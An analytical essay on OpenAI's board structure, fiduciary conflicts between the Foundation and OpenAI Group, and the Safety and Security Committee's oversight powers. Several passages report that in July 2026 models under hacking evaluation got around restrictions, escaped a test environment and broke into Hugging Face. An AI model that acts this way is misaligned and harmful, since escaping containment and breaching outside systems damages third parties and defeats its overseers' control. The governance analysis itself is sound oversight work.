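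*Weinberger* protects a company's minority stockholders against whoever controls it. At OpenAI, this would mostly mean protecting Microsoft and the other investors against the Foundation, which is the reverse of what critics of the shared boards worry about. The Foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI Group. If it owned all of it, the conflict would be much smaller, because Delaware directors may run a wholly owned subsidiary for its parent's benefit.

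The same court considered the duties of a charity's directors in *Oberly v. Kirby* in 1991. Delaware's attorney general had challenged a deal over stock that a family foundation held in Alleghany, a company in which the family had a large interest. The court judged the directors by corporate rules rather than trust law, which can undo a self-interested deal even if it is fair. But it said that people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

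Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* relied on this idea to oppose OpenAI's original plan, arguing that removing nonprofit control would breach the directors' special duty and threaten the charitable purpose. The same argument would apply if the Foundation's board tried to give up the Class N stock. *Oberly* is less helpful against neglect. A court would rarely second-guess disinterested directors who considered replacing a company director and decided against it, and it would have even less to examine if they never considered the question.

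Sharing directors was less of a legal problem before OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the agreement governing OpenAI's old commercial entity put the charitable mission above everything else. A person who helped govern both organizations therefore had one overriding duty. Since the restructuring, shared directors have had two different duties on everything except safety and security.

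### A decision in which the duties diverge

Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, without charge, the staff, research access, models and other support it reasonably needs. If the two cannot agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Suppose the Foundation needed engineers and computing time to check OpenAI Group's safety claims for itself, and these would cost the company $400 million a year. The Foundation owns roughly a quarter of the company, so it would indirectly bear about $100 million of the cost, and other stockholders would bear the remaining $300 million. A Foundation director should want to request these resources if the mission reasonably requires them. A director of OpenAI Group has a contract to honor but also has to consider the other stockholders' $300 million, and so has a reason to argue that the Foundation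 could manage with less.

Separate boards would probably argue about how much the Foundation should ask for, and the Foundation would win because paragraph 13 gives it the final say. With shared boards, the same people would decide how much to ask for and have to explain the cost to investors. They could easily settle on a modest request without arguing, and the Foundation would then never use its final say.

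The public evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it. The agreement for the free services is secret. In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also quoted testimony in the Musk trial from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That description is strangely narrow, because the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can stop its releases. The Foundation may lack oversight staff only because it has been slow to hire anyone. Its first full-time employees started in March 2026.

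A possible gift of stock to the federal government would be a clearer test. According to the same review, OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake, and has not said whether its own 5% would be new shares or existing ones, which could include the Foundation's. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% is $62.5 billion. If OpenAI Group issued new shares, every holder would lose 5% of their stake's value, and the Foundation would lose about $15 billion. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, it would lose $62.5 billion and the other stockholders would lose nothing. A Foundation director should refuse the second option, but a director thinking only of OpenAI Group's other stockholders would welcome it. The two nonprofit-only directors should make this kind of decision as a committee, with their own lawyer.

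### The case for sharing

OpenAI says it shares directors to make sure that the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success "advance together". More specific arguments for sharing are that it gives the Foundation better information, lets it act faster, and avoids creating a rival to the company's board.

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) gives the information argument some theoretical support. It models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive, who knows more about the business than the directors do. The chief executive gets better advice by telling them more, but wants to stay in control, and well-informed directors are better able to overrule the chief executive. A more independent board is more likely to do so, so the chief executive tells it less. Stockholders can therefore do better with a friendlier board, which intervenes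 less, because the chief executive tells it more.

One argument for sharing directors is that a Foundation board made up of outsiders might hear only what OpenAI's managers wanted it to hear. Shared directors get the company's papers, question its executives and see how earlier decisions turned out. A board of shared directors is therefore less likely to remove a director or block a deal because it has misunderstood the business.

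However, the model fits OpenAI imperfectly because it is about maximizing a company's value, whereas the Foundation sometimes has to accept a lower value. Adams and Ferreira also consider countries where companies have two boards, one to manage and one to supervise. Separating the two jobs lets chief executives take advice without giving their supervisors information that could be used against them, so making the supervisors more independent does less harm. OpenAI has two boards, but it loses this benefit because the same people sit on both.

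OpenAI's rules weaken the information argument further. As an observer, Kolter receives everything regularly shared with OpenAI Group's board. If an observer can learn enough to oversee the company's most dangerous decisions, the other Foundation directors probably don't need votes on its board just to stay informed.

Sharing directors also can't give them information that the company's managers don't have. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible, according to Not For Private Gain. Overlapping boards could not have shortened that delay, because the information was missing much further down in the company.

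Sharing directors could save time in an emergency, when two boards with different members might need two meetings and two rounds of explanation. But most of what the Foundation does with its Class N stock is not urgent, and a few days' delay in appointing a director or approving a merger would hardly matter.

The best argument for sharing directors is that separate boards could become rivals. A fully separate Foundation board could veto a sale that OpenAI Group had negotiated for months, or replace directors whose reasons it had never heard. Executives and investors who lost an argument at one board would learn to take it to the other. A good chief executive would also be harder to recruit if either board could make the job impossible. Some overlap helps with these problems, but two or three shared directors could explain each board's reasoning to the other about as well as nine can.

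### The case against sharing

The main objection to sharing directors is that people are bad at judging their own decisions. Suppose OpenAI Group's board signs a contract that turns out to harm the mission. The Foundation's board should then consider whether to keep the directors who approved it, but most of its own members would be among them. They were already persuaded by the arguments for the contract, so even honest directors would probably be persuaded again.

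A second board is useful partly because it might notice something the first one missed. Nine directors who sit on both boards provide little of this benefit, however well they understand their duties.

Sharing directors also changes whom the Class N stock protects. Not For Private Gain argues that if most Foundation directors are loyal mainly to the company, the main effect of their appointment power is to protect those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. Protection from a hostile takeover could be good for the mission, but it also protects the directors' own positions. Because sitting Foundation directors choose new ones, a new majority that cared more about the mission could not get in without their votes.

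Other critics think the nonprofit's control is already nominal. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

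Weissman's claim is too strong. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, although the dismissal did not last, and Kolter has since testified that the Safety and Security Committee formally requested delays to two model releases. But these examples do not show that the shared directors supervise the company well. A mostly different board dismissed Altman, before the current structure existed, and the committee's chair is one of the two directors who are not shared. There is no public example of the Foundation's full board using its Class N powers against the wishes of OpenAI Group's board, and such a conflict is hard to imagine when the boards share nine directors.

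On balance, there is a good case for some overlap between the boards, but not for nine shared directors. OpenAI could get most of the benefits with a few shared directors and several more observers.

### Would separate boards be enough?

Separate boards would stop people from reviewing their own work, but almost all of the Foundation's wealth would still be in OpenAI stock. According to the tax filing described by Slashdot, it began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. It ended the year with $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI Group and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, which are probably the warrant.

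OpenAI presents the nonprofit's stake in the company as a strength. It told California's attorney general in May 2025 that a large stake would give the nonprofit the resources to spread the benefits of AI (OpenAI, 2025). Taylor wrote when he announced the restructuring that the more the company succeeds, the more the stake will be worth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports OpenAI's view that equity and control together let the Foundation's giving grow with the business. This is all true, but it also means that anything that slows the business costs the Foundation money.

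The value of the Foundation's stake has grown a lot since the tax filing. In June, Garfinkle (2026) gave OpenAI's last valuation as $852 billion, and in September Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion. These figures suggest that the Foundation then owned about 23.5% of the company, down from 26% because new investors had diluted its share. In November, OpenAI was reported to have raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026). If the Foundation still owns 23.5%, its stake is now worth about $290 billion.

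These numbers allow a rough estimate of what delaying a release would cost. If holding back a model for three months delayed all of OpenAI's future profits by three months, then at a 12% annual discount rate the company would lose 2.8% of its value, or $35 billion, and the Foundation would lose about $8 billion. This is an extreme case, because one model is not the whole business. If the delay affected only a fifth of future profits, the Foundation would lose about $1.6 billion. In March 2026 the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, so one delay could cost it more than a year of grants.

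An unsafe release can also destroy value. Suppose the release carried a small chance of a disaster that would halve the company's value and cost the Foundation about $147 billion. Someone who cared only about the Foundation's wealth would accept the $1.6 billion cost of a delay if the chance of disaster was more than about 1.1%. If the disaster would also do $1 trillion of harm to people outside the company, someone who counted that harm too would delay if the chance was more than about 0.14%. The numbers are invented, but any harm to outsiders would make the second threshold lower than the first. When the chance of disaster falls between the two, a delay would serve the Foundation's mission but reduce its expected wealth.

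The 2025 agreements bar directors from considering stockholders' interests in safety decisions. The Foundation is itself a stockholder, so the ban, read literally, covers its own $290 billion stake. But a director could reason that the money would pay for medical research that benefits humanity, so a delay would hurt the mission. That argument isn't absurd, and an attorney general would find it hard to detect. A director who has never sat on OpenAI Group's board could reason the same way.

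The warrant complicates this further. A tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The price has already more than doubled since October 2025, so roughly 11% a year from now on would be enough. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant encourages speed and could bias decisions about releasing models.

This worry seems overstated for the next few years. OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price when the warrant expires in 2040, which leaves plenty of time to recover from a three-month delay. If the company never made up the delay, the final price might be 2% or 3% lower, which would matter much only if the price would otherwise be just above the target. The incentive for speed should therefore be strongest in the late 2030s.

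The warrant could encourage risk-taking much sooner. It pays nothing for an eightfold rise, and its value can't fall below zero if the company collapses. Suppose the Foundation must choose between a certain eightfold rise and an even chance of a fourteenfold rise or total failure. Its ordinary shares would be worth more on average with the certain rise, but only the gamble could make the warrant pay. Whether the warrant could outweigh the ordinary shares depends on how many shares it covers, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

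The Foundation could reduce its financial interest by selling ordinary shares, especially after a stock market listing. It would keep its power to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N stock, but it would have fewer votes to protect them from removal. If it cut its stake to 10%, holders of about 74% of the other shares could remove a director, compared with about 87% today. The sale would probably still be worthwhile, since the Foundation would choose the replacement.

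## Safeguards for the nonprofit's separate judgment

The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's shared boards and the Foundation's large stake in the company in return for safeguards. Eight paragraphs of the California memorandum directly concern whether the Foundation's board can form its own view of what the company does. The table lists them with the ratings Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. "Presumed compliant" generally means that no public information pointed to a breach.

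| Paragraph | Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | Directors accept a danger because avoiding it would cost stockholders money | Potentially noncompliant |
| 9 | The SSC belongs to the Foundation and has an approval right | The company is the only judge of its own safety | Presumed compliant |
| 10 | The SSC's chair observes OpenAI Group's board without joining it | The chair defends decisions he voted for, or never hears about them | Presumed compliant |
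| 11 | The SSC can require safety measures or halt a release | The company's own risk thresholds are too loose | Compliant |
| 13 | OpenAI Group gives the Foundation free staff and technology | The Foundation cannot check what the company tells it | Potentially noncompliant |
| 14 | A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | The SSC's chair has no ally without a company role | To be determined |
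| 17 | OpenAI Group publishes a report every year | Outsiders cannot judge its progress on the mission | To be determined |
| 21 | Shared directors take yearly training | Directors confuse their two roles | Presumed compliant |

### The mission-only rule

Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI Group's certificate includes the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions. The rule also applies to the SSC's members.

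In its November 2025 review of the restructuring, Not For Private Gain called the rule the most important part of the outcome. Because the rule gives shared directors a single duty, divided loyalty should do the least harm on the most dangerous issues.

The rule works only if the directors recognize that a decision is about safety. Holding back a dangerous model clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a military contract, a shorter testing schedule, or a plan to move engineers from safety research to products. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security". Not For Private Gain asked for one, and also asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If the board treats such a decision as ordinary business, the directors can weigh stockholders' returns again.

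OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that the company must publish under the 2025 agreements, contains a more extreme example. OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project is close to building AGI first and is committed to safety. Keeping this promise could wipe out most of the value of stockholders' shares. That loss would be irrelevant under the mission-only rule, but under the usual balancing it would probably lead directors to break the promise.

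The mission is also broad. A director can sincerely believe that releasing a model quickly benefits humanity, because doctors and scientists would use it. The rule excludes money as a reason for a release and leaves everything else to the directors' judgment. A violation is hard to prove unless the minutes record a financial motive.

*OpenAI Report Card* criticizes OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement. The omission probably doesn't change the rule, since the memorandum uses the mission in the Foundation's certificate. But a mission that mentioned safety would leave directors less room to argue for speed.

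Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with paragraph 8 because of several incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. That reading seems too broad, because the paragraph controls what directors may consider. Nothing public shows that directors made any of the decisions that led to the break-in. Employees seem to have made them, and the paragraph does not bind employees directly.

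The drafting may also leave a gap. The memorandum lists the changes to OpenAI Group's certificate that need the Foundation's written approval, but the list does not mention the mission-only rule. Removing the rule would still break OpenAI's promise to California, so the gap matters only if the attorney general fails to notice or decides not to act.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was much weaker at first. Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that Altman would lead it and that its job was to make recommendations. In September, Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had left the committee and that it could now delay launches. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

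Paragraph 9 makes the SSC a committee of the Foundation's board, because OpenAI Group's board could weaken or dissolve a committee of its own. The SSC has authority over safety practices in developing and deploying models. A committee of one corporation can't automatically give orders to another, so the Foundation and OpenAI Group must also sign a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

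OpenAI has not published this contract or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the SSC's powers. It must give the contract and any important amendments to California's attorney general, so at least one outsider should have read it. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some security procedures secret, but those reasons don't seem to apply to the clause that defines what the committee can approve.

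Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power became more important during 2026 because of a gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets those thresholds. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025 and that it contained no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, although OpenAI had by then put a model called Astra in that category for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

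Paragraph 10 bars the SSC's chair, Kolter, from sitting on OpenAI Group's board but lets him attend all board and committee meetings. He receives whatever the board regularly receives, and anything else it receives about AI safety and security. This design is sensible because he hears the company's plans without having voted for them and owes no duty to its stockholders.

But the paragraph covers only the chair. Shared directors can fill the SSC's other seats, and if the committee decides by majority vote, they could outvote the chair. The Foundation's board, where nine of the 11 members are shared directors, could also reduce the SSC's authority. The board would have to notify California's attorney general first but would not need permission.

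Kolter's right to information is limited too, because it covers only what the company's board sees. If managers don't tell the board about a problem, paragraph 10 does not entitle him to hear about it.

### Two formal requests for delay

Most of what is known about the SSC's record comes from Kolter's testimony on May 12, 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed a model. He testified that nobody had pushed back when the SSC used its authority.

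This is the best public evidence that any of the safeguards works. The informal delays are also encouraging, because they suggest the committee reads what it receives and asks for more.

It's still hard to know how much the two requests show. Kolter testified about 20 months after the SSC gained the power to delay launches. The public record does not identify the models or give the length of the delays, and it is unclear whether either request came after October 2025, when OpenAI Group got its own board. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for short delays that did the company little harm. A delay of several months to a major model, against the managers' wishes, would be much stronger evidence, but there is no public example of one.

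### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and it was the hardest test so far of the Foundation's oversight.

After the break-in, OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from" the SSC and regularly briefing the committee on new controls. A week later, OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the committee. Much less is known about the SSC's role before July 21. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a long August account of the company's findings, does not mention the committee.

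OpenAI's investigation found that an internal team had seen agents getting around their restrictions in late May, about eight weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the company restarted its tests. OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

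If the leaders did not understand the warnings, a committee of part-time directors probably didn't either. Access to the company's board papers would not have helped, because the information had not reached a high enough level of the company to appear in them.

The power to halt releases would not have helped either. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a committee that looked only at models close to launch would not have examined it. The SSC's authority also covers development, so it could have asked how the company contained models during testing, but whether it did is not public.

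OpenAI later paused some of its training and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can restart it. It has not made clear whether its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) required the pause or managers chose it. OpenAI could say which without revealing any secrets, and the answer would be strong evidence of how much influence the committee has.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published their own investigation in August, but it covered the models' behavior, not the directors'. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 3, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida were looking into the incident. None of these government bodies appears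 to have published findings about the Foundation's board or the SSC.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who focus on "rogue" models instead of management's decisions may end up making OpenAI's defense for it. Overlooking directors' decisions carries the same risk. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the Senate inquiry began with 16 questions for Altman, but Kolter would be better placed to say what the SSC knew.

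A dispute over dismissals has since made the committee's access to information look less secure. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They sent an open letter to the SSC and two other bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

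The reasons for the firings are disputed. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and did not link the firings to METR or the incident. But even if OpenAI was right to fire them, part-time directors depend on employees who are willing to report bad news. The SSC would be a natural body to hear both sides and publish its conclusions, though there is no public sign that it has.

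### Staff who answer to the Foundation

The free staff and technology described in paragraph 13 could help most with this problem, because the Foundation doesn't have to wait for information to reach the company's board.

The Foundation has so far shown little sign of using this right for oversight. Besides the lack of oversight staff, Not For Private Gain noted that the SSC's members are all part-time directors and that the Foundation still had no chief executive in September 2026.

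OpenAI's position seems to be that safety work belongs in the company. Taylor testified to that effect, and Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, reported Kolter's testimony that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety. This position makes some sense, because the people who understand the models best work at the company, and a charity would waste resources by building a second safety department of the same size.

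But those 200 people report to the company's managers, who can reorganize them. One group Kolter described in May was the preparedness team, which worked on the framework for judging dangerous capabilities. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A committee with even a few staff of its own could check for itself whether the team still exists.

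The Foundation would do better to hire these people than to borrow them under paragraph 13. A borrowed employee expects to go back to the company and may hesitate to embarrass a future boss. Ten specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million, or 1% of the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in a year. The Foundation could then use paragraph 13 to get them access to the company's models and records.

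Outside experts could also help. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Assessors like these would help the SSC most if they reported to it directly, and the Foundation could use paragraph 13 to ask for that.

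### Christiano and the word "current"

The OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. It also put him on the SSC and made him an observer at OpenAI Group, neither of which paragraph 14 requires. *OpenAI Report Card* says the Foundation did "the bare minimum", which is a little harsh about this appointment, though fair about the number of directors.

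Christiano is a strong choice for the job because he can probably judge for himself whether the company's technical explanations make sense, which few directors of any company could do. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. As a former employee, he may still have a financial interest from his time at OpenAI, which the announcement did not address.

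Christiano's appointment may not meet the exact terms of paragraph 14, which requires a "current" director. If that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, he does not qualify, and one of the seven directors shared at the time should have left OpenAI Group's board.

The rest of the memorandum somewhat supports the stricter reading. Paragraph 3 refers to the mission as "currently codified" in the nonprofit's certificate, and paragraph 9 refers to "current practice prior to the Recapitalization". Both phrases describe the situation around the time of signing. But even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. A court would probably accept it too, because the requirement was meant to give the Foundation a second director without a vote at the company, and the Foundation now has one.

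The two readings would lead to different boards. Moving a sitting director would have reduced the number of shared directors by one. That person would have known the company well but would have taken part in its earlier decisions. Appointing Christiano brings in a fresh view and leaves nine shared directors. If OpenAI could do only one, appointing Christiano seems better for the mission, but the Foundation could easily do both.

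Paragraph 14 sets a deadline for the second nonprofit-only director but doesn't say how long the arrangement must last. If Christiano resigned next year, OpenAI could argue that it had already met the requirement. That argument would be weak, because a safeguard lasting only a few months would be pointless, but clearer drafting would have ruled it out. The memorandum also guarantees only the SSC's chair a place at OpenAI Group's board meetings, so Christiano's role as an observer depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

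Christiano is also a senior technical advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to a footnote to the announcement, as an advisor he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal therefore seems to apply to his government work and not to his work for the SSC. It protects CAISI from the appearance of favoring OpenAI, but CAISI loses his help with evaluations.

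It does less to protect the SSC from the government. If a federal agency badly wanted a model that the committee was considering delaying, Christiano would be helping to decide something in which his other employer had an interest, and the footnote does not cover this. This is a smaller worry than a director's business ties to OpenAI, because he has no obvious way to profit from the decision, but the Foundation should still explain what he would do.

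Some nonprofit leaders wanted much more separation than two directors can provide. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that they looked to the 1990s, when California's nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies and their charitable assets went to new foundations with independent boards. A commission that OpenAI convened in 2025 also called for clearer separation between the charitable mission and the business. The insurance cases are a good precedent for protecting a charity's money but a weaker one for overseeing a company, because the new foundations were separate from the insurers. The OpenAI Foundation has to control OpenAI Group as well as give money away, so it needs people who know the business.

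### Public reports and training

Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. This improves on Delaware law, which requires a PBC to report only to its stockholders, and only every two years.

The first report does not seem to have appeared. Not For Private Gain found none in September 2026, when it wrote only that the report was due "soon", and there was no public sign of one in early December. The paragraph does not set a date. If it means that a report must come out within each year, OpenAI was more than a month late by early December, but if it means a report about each year, taking a few months to write it would be normal.

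The report's content may be a bigger problem than its date. A PBC's board decides what to report about the interests it serves (Ebrahim 2026). OpenAI Group therefore reports on its own progress, and it could fill the report with the Foundation's grants and useful things people have done with its models. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover when the SSC has used its powers, what resources it has, and how shared directors handle their conflicting duties. The simplest solution would be for the SSC to write its own chapter, including how many models it reviewed and how many it delayed.

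Paragraph 21 requires shared directors to take annual training on the duties they owe to each board. This is the weakest of the safeguards. It could help someone who doesn't realize that a Foundation director must ignore what a decision would do for OpenAI Group's investors. But experienced directors with lawyers to advise them rarely fail because they don't know their duties. The main difficulty is that they have to judge their own decisions, and training can't do much about that.

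The choice of teachers is also odd, because OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors how to oversee the company. The training would be more useful if the Foundation's own lawyer took the directors through real decisions in which their two duties conflicted. It isn't publicly known whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. The deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf in 2025.

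### Who can enforce the agreements

California's attorney general can sue OpenAI for breaking the memorandum, and Delaware's attorney general obtained mostly the same promises. The public has no clear way to enforce the memorandum because it applies only to the parties that made it.

If OpenAI Group ignored the SSC, the Foundation itself could also sue to enforce the contract that gives the committee its approval right. But the Foundation's board would have to vote to sue a company that most of its members also govern, so a suit would probably happen only after a complete breakdown in relations between the two boards.

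An attorney general has to learn that something is wrong before enforcing the memorandum. Members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available four times a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations. Nothing about these meetings is public. The Foundation must pay for experts the attorney general hires to review major transactions, such as a change of control, but the memorandum doesn't require it to pay for experts who investigate a safety failure.

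The memorandum sets no fines. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep its promises, which would work well for a missing report or an empty board seat. It would be much harder to write an order that made directors exercise independent judgment. The attorney general's agreement not to object also depended on OpenAI giving accurate information, so a serious falsehood could reopen the whole restructuring. But a court seems very unlikely to undo it after investors have put in many billions of dollars.

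California also has reasons to want OpenAI to prosper. The memorandum's first commitment is to keep the company's headquarters in the state, and its opening pages mention jobs and tax revenue. This does not mean the attorney general will be lenient. California has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and issued a subpoena.

A state AI safety law, SB 53, adds penalties for developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with this law and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it "a watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and points out that it largely covers models released to the public. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was internal, so the promises that carry penalties may not cover a similar incident.

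### What *Musk v. Altman* settled

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* considered the conduct of OpenAI's leaders, but the trial settled very little about the duties of OpenAI's boards. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich insiders, and he also sued OpenAI and Microsoft. According to LBC, he sought $150 billion in damages for the nonprofit and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles.

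The judge split the trial into two phases, and the jury first considered whether the defendants were liable (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). The jury sided with Altman in May 2026, and Musk said he planned to appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that, in evidence about oversight, a former director who had voted to fire Altman, a former safety employee and an expert on nonprofit governance each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. But the jury had to decide whether particular defendants were liable to Musk, not whether nine people can faithfully serve on two boards, whether the SSC has enough staff, or whether OpenAI has complied with the 2025 agreements.

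The verdict doesn't stop either attorney general from suing over what the Foundation's directors do now. California's memorandum expressly reserves the attorney general's rights, and a claim that the directors neglected their duty to supervise OpenAI Group would concern different conduct from the claims Musk lost. A win for Musk would not necessarily have fixed the oversight problem either, because removing Altman would have left the other shared directors on both boards.

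The public has so far learned more about the safeguards from the lawsuit than from the agreements. Kolter described the two delays because a lawyer questioned him under oath, and OpenAI has not published a fuller account.

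## Evidence from foundation-owned companies outside AI

OpenAI's two boards have existed in their present form for little more than a year, and one company is too small a sample to show whether sharing directors weakens oversight. Northern Europe offers a larger sample. Denmark has had about 1,100 nonprofits that own or run businesses, and they range from sharing no directors with their companies to sharing all of them.

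### Industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls an ordinary company, usually because the company's founder gave it the shares late in life. Under Danish law the founder can't take the gift back. The foundation's directors generally choose their own successors, so no outside shareholder can vote them out. Industrial foundations control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk in Denmark, and Bosch and Bertelsmann in Germany.

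Foundation-owned companies are rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares. According to a press article quoted in Jones's *Enterprise Foundations*, the OpenAI Foundation has more leeway because it is a public charity, which is a different legal form.

Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because the people in charge own no shares and face no threat of takeover. Danish foundation directors earned about $13,600 a year on average, a third of what directors of other listed companies earned. But the companies have been roughly as profitable as their competitors. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) compares foundations with one another to try to explain this.

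### How the study scored distance

The idea Hansmann and Thomsen tested comes from an earlier version of the study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). In that paper, "managerial distance" meant roughly how far removed a foundation's board is from the running of its company. They expected a more distant board to judge the company as an outside owner would, because managers would have fewer chances to lobby it, its directors would identify with the foundation instead of the company, and it would suffer less from groupthink. They also thought a board could be too distant, and doubted, for example, that directors who lived and met in Tahiti could govern a Danish company well.

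The 2018 version covers 110 companies outside finance from 2003 to 2008. In each, a foundation held more than half of the votes. Each company also had at least 50 employees or passed a low threshold for assets or sales. The researchers gave every company one point for each "yes" to six questions. The highest possible score was five, because a company's outside shares can't be both listed and unlisted. They measured performance by return on assets, which is profit before interest and taxes as a percentage of everything the company owns.

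| Question | Average return if no | Average return if yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do two or fewer people sit on both boards? | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Do outsiders own some unlisted shares? | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Do some shares trade on the stock exchange? | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Does the foundation own more than one company? | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Does the foundation have a different address? | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Does its charter state a general charitable purpose? | 4.0% | 5.4% |

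After adjusting for each company's size, age and industry and for the year, the researchers found that each extra point on the score was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher. A difference of one standard deviation in the score (1.2 points) corresponds to about 1.3 percentage points of return, which is large given that the average company earned 5%.

The effect of shared directors alone is less certain. Adjusting for the rest of the index and the company's other characteristics reduces the raw gap from 2.6 percentage points to about 1.4. That estimate is only weakly significant, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost three.

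The total score is also a poor guide to OpenAI, and the figures on board overlap alone are more useful. The Foundation would probably get one point because OpenAI Group's unlisted shares have outside owners and another for its broad purpose. The average Danish foundation scored 2.1, so OpenAI would look fairly normal even though the Foundation and OpenAI Group have almost the same directors.

| Share of the foundation's directors who also served the company | Share of observations | Average return on assets |
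| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| Over 25%, up to 50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| Over 50%, up to 75% | 18% | 3.9% |
| Over 75%, but not all | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

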